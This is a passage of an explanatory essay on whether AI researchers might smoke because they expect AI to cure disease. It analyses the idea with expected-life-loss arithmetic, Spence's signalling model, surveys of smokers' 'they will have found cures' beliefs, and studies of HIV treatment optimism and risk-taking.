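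Great confidence in AI could even be a reason to take better care of oneself, because someone who expects a much longer life has more years to lose by dying early than someone who expects an ordinary lifespan. Suppose a researcher expects AI to cure most diseases by 2040 and to give people another hundred years of life. If smoking raises her chance of dying before 2040 by just one percentage point, she loses an expected year of life (0.01 × 100).

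### Smoking as a costly signal

Sankar said that researchers smoke to show one another how much they believe, so the missing prize might be their colleagues' admiration. People sometimes accept a loss to show that they are sincere. A costly signal is an act that shows a belief or quality because people who lack it would lose too much by doing the same.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when this succeeds. In his example, an employer cannot tell which applicants are more productive. Some are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education of level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a required level, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else.

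A less productive applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is less than the lower wage of 1 if *y*\* is more than 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

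Smoking passes the first part of this test. According to the table, a believer who puts the chance of a timely cancer cure at 90% would expect to lose 7.0 years of life to a lifetime of smoking, and a doubter who puts it at 10% would expect to lose 9.7. But for smoking to separate them, their colleagues' admiration would have to be worth more than 7.0 years of life and less than 9.7, and hardly anyone values admiration that highly. Smoking works better as a signal if AI cures nearly everything, because the expected losses are then 1.9 and 9.1 years.

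However, colleagues can see only that someone smokes now, not whether they will smoke for life. Anyone who smokes until 40 and then quits loses about a year of life. Allowing for how likely each thinks a cancer cure is, the believer expects to lose 0.7 years and the doubter 0.97, a difference of about three months. An ambitious doubter who thought a reputation for faith in AI was worth losing a year of life would smoke too, and one who planned to quit before 30 would risk almost nothing. In *Cigarette smoking in childhood and risk of all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, people who had quit before 30 were no more likely to die than people who had never smoked. Those who quit in their thirties had almost the same overall risk as never-smokers, although they were nearly twice as likely to die of chronic lung disease.

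People also smoke for other reasons, which weakens the signal further. Spence noted that people may enjoy education or want it for status, and that these rewards count as well as the wage. Similarly, someone who smokes to concentrate or to meet investors needs no extra reward to smoke. About 58 of Sankar's 2,000 researchers would probably smoke anyway. If another 20 took it up to show their belief in AI, a colleague who saw one of the 78 smokers outside would have about a one in four chance of seeing someone who had started for that reason.

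As a signal, taking up smoking also doesn't show whether someone is hopeful or despairing about AI. TechSpot suggested that the smokers might think there is no future to worry about, and measured by expected years of life lost, that belief is a better reason to smoke than hope for a cancer cure. A person who sees an even chance that AI will kill everyone before smoking can do any harm has an expected loss of 5 years from smoking, because extinction would make heart disease irrelevant as well as cancer. For a person who sees an even chance of a cancer cure, the expected loss is 8.3 years.

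Researchers could still use cigarettes as a badge if enough of them agreed on what smoking meant. Members of a club recognise one another by their ties, whatever the ties cost. But Sankar's line about having all one's chips in implies that smoking proves sincerity, and a badge that anyone can wear with little sacrifice doesn't prove that.

A public bet would do this much better. Suppose two researchers can each bet $1,000 at even odds that a particular cancer will be curable by 2036. The one who thinks this 90% likely expects to gain $800, and the one who thinks it 10% likely expects to lose $800, so only believers have a financial reason to accept. The bet also specifies a prediction and a deadline, so everyone can see who was right.

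### "They will have found cures"

Smokers expected a cure for cancer long before anyone said AI would find one. Psychologists study this expectation as a self-exempting belief, which lets smokers accept that smoking is dangerous but think the danger does not apply to them. In *Bulletproof skeptics in life's jungle*, Oakes, Chapman and colleagues (2004) asked 685 smokers and 117 recent quitters in Australia about 18 beliefs that people use to excuse smoking. Later researchers have used the same questions to measure how common these excuses are.

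Guillaumier, Bonevski and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Exempting Beliefs and Intention to Quit Smoking*, put 16 of these statements to 354 smokers seeking welfare aid in Sydney in 2012. One statement, almost exactly the belief in Sankar's story, was that "they will have found cures" for cancer and smoking's other harms by the time the smoker might fall ill. Only 35 people (9.9%) agreed with it, while 47% agreed that it is dangerous to cross the street, a way of saying that everything carries risks.

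Fewer than 4% of these smokers had a university degree, so they are a poor guide to how many AI researchers would agree. But the survey shows that people can believe a cure is coming without any theory about machine intelligence.

The Dutch survey by Kleinjan and colleagues included a similar excuse. Smokers rated twelve ways of finishing the sentence "Smoking can make me ill, but…" from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree). "Medical science will invent something" averaged 2.46, the second-lowest score. The most popular excuse, that not everyone gets sick from smoking, averaged 4.13. Smokers who agreed more with the excuses overall were less likely to have quit eight months later, but the analysis does not show how much the hope of a cure contributed.

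These findings fit the familiar explanation that people who smoke despite knowing the harm use excuses to ease their discomfort. Guillaumier and colleagues cite an earlier Australian survey in which former smokers held fewer self-exempting beliefs than current smokers, perhaps because they no longer needed them. In Sydney, smokers with no plans to quit held the strongest such beliefs, but the researchers warn that not wanting to quit could lead to the beliefs rather than the other way round.

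Sankar's story needs the belief to come first, and none of these surveys tested whether expecting a cure makes non-smokers start.

### Did HIV treatment make people take more risks?

A better test is what people did when an effective treatment for a deadly disease did arrive. In the mid-1990s, doctors began treating HIV with combinations of drugs, known as highly active antiretroviral therapy (HAART), which sharply reduced illness and death. Many public health workers worried that people would become careless about infection, an attitude researchers called "treatment optimism".

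In 2004, Crepaz and colleagues combined the results of 25 studies, as the HIV news site aidsmap reported in *Taking HAART not associated with sexual risk taking*. They found that people with HIV who were receiving antiretroviral treatment were no more likely to have unprotected sex than those who weren't. In the typical study, 33% of the treated group reported it, against 44% of the untreated group. But among people who thought that treatment or a low level of virus made HIV less infectious, 49% reported unprotected sex, against 38% of those who did not think so.

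That gap of 11 percentage points is the best evidence here that medical optimism goes with risk-taking. But it does not show which came first, and Crepaz's team suggested that some people might have adopted the belief after taking risks, to feel less guilty. The optimists were also partly right about the medicine, since later research showed that people whose treatment keeps the virus undetectable do not pass it on through sex.

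Two studies followed the same men over time to test whether treatment optimism leads to risky sex or the reverse, with conflicting results. Huebner and colleagues surveyed young gay and bisexual men in Arizona, New Mexico and Texas, 837 of them in 1998–99 and 561 in 2000–01. According to aidsmap's *Risky sex leads to treatment optimism, not the other way round*, optimism in the first survey did not predict risky sex in the second, but risky sex in the first predicted optimism in the second. One would expect the same pattern if smokers adopted a belief in AI to excuse their habit.

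Stolte, Dukers and colleagues (2004), in *Homosexual men change to risky sex when perceiving less threat of HIV/AIDS*, found evidence for the opposite order. They interviewed 217 HIV-negative men in Amsterdam every six months and looked for switches from protected to unprotected sex with casual partners. The more a man felt that HIV had become less of a threat, the more likely he was to switch to unprotected receptive sex, with an odds ratio of 1.60. Interviewing every six months let them catch changes that a survey two years later might miss. However, only 30 men made that switch, and the plausible range for the odds ratio was 1.16 to 2.22. Most of the men were not optimistic to begin with, and aidsmap reports that they tended to disagree strongly that HAART cured HIV.

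Later research has not settled the question. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Treatment Optimism and HIV Acquisition* (2017) found no statistically significant link among men without HIV. EATG's *Perceptions of HIV severity raise prevention challenges among MSM* describes a survey of 1,072 Dutch men in which 77% still considered HIV a severe illness, and those who considered it milder took more risks.

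*No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* examined participants in a trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV. They did not know whether they had the drug or a placebo, and the researchers compared those who guessed that they had the drug with those who guessed that they didn't. Both groups later had fewer partners for receptive anal sex and used condoms with more of them. Before the trial, those who thought they had the drug had averaged 12.8 partners in three months, against 7.7 for the others, so here too the riskier behaviour came before the belief.

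The closest example of a mistaken belief in a cure comes from Kenya. *Association of Attitudes and Beliefs towards Antiretroviral Therapy with HIV-Seroprevalence* reports a survey of 1,655 people in the city of Kisumu. Most had heard of antiretroviral drugs, and 23% of those wrongly thought the drugs cured HIV. Men who believed this had about twice the odds of having HIV, but the survey found no such link among women. The belief may have led some men to take risks, although men who already knew they were infected also had more reason to hope for a cure.

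These studies make it plausible that optimism about a treatment leads some people to take more risks, but the effect seems modest and often runs the other way. It would probably be even weaker for starting to smoke. Many people find sex less enjoyable with a condom, so believing that HIV is less dangerous removes a reason to put up with one, whereas a non-smoker isn't putting up with anything by not smoking. The closer comparison is with a researcher who already smokes and would like to stop worrying about it.
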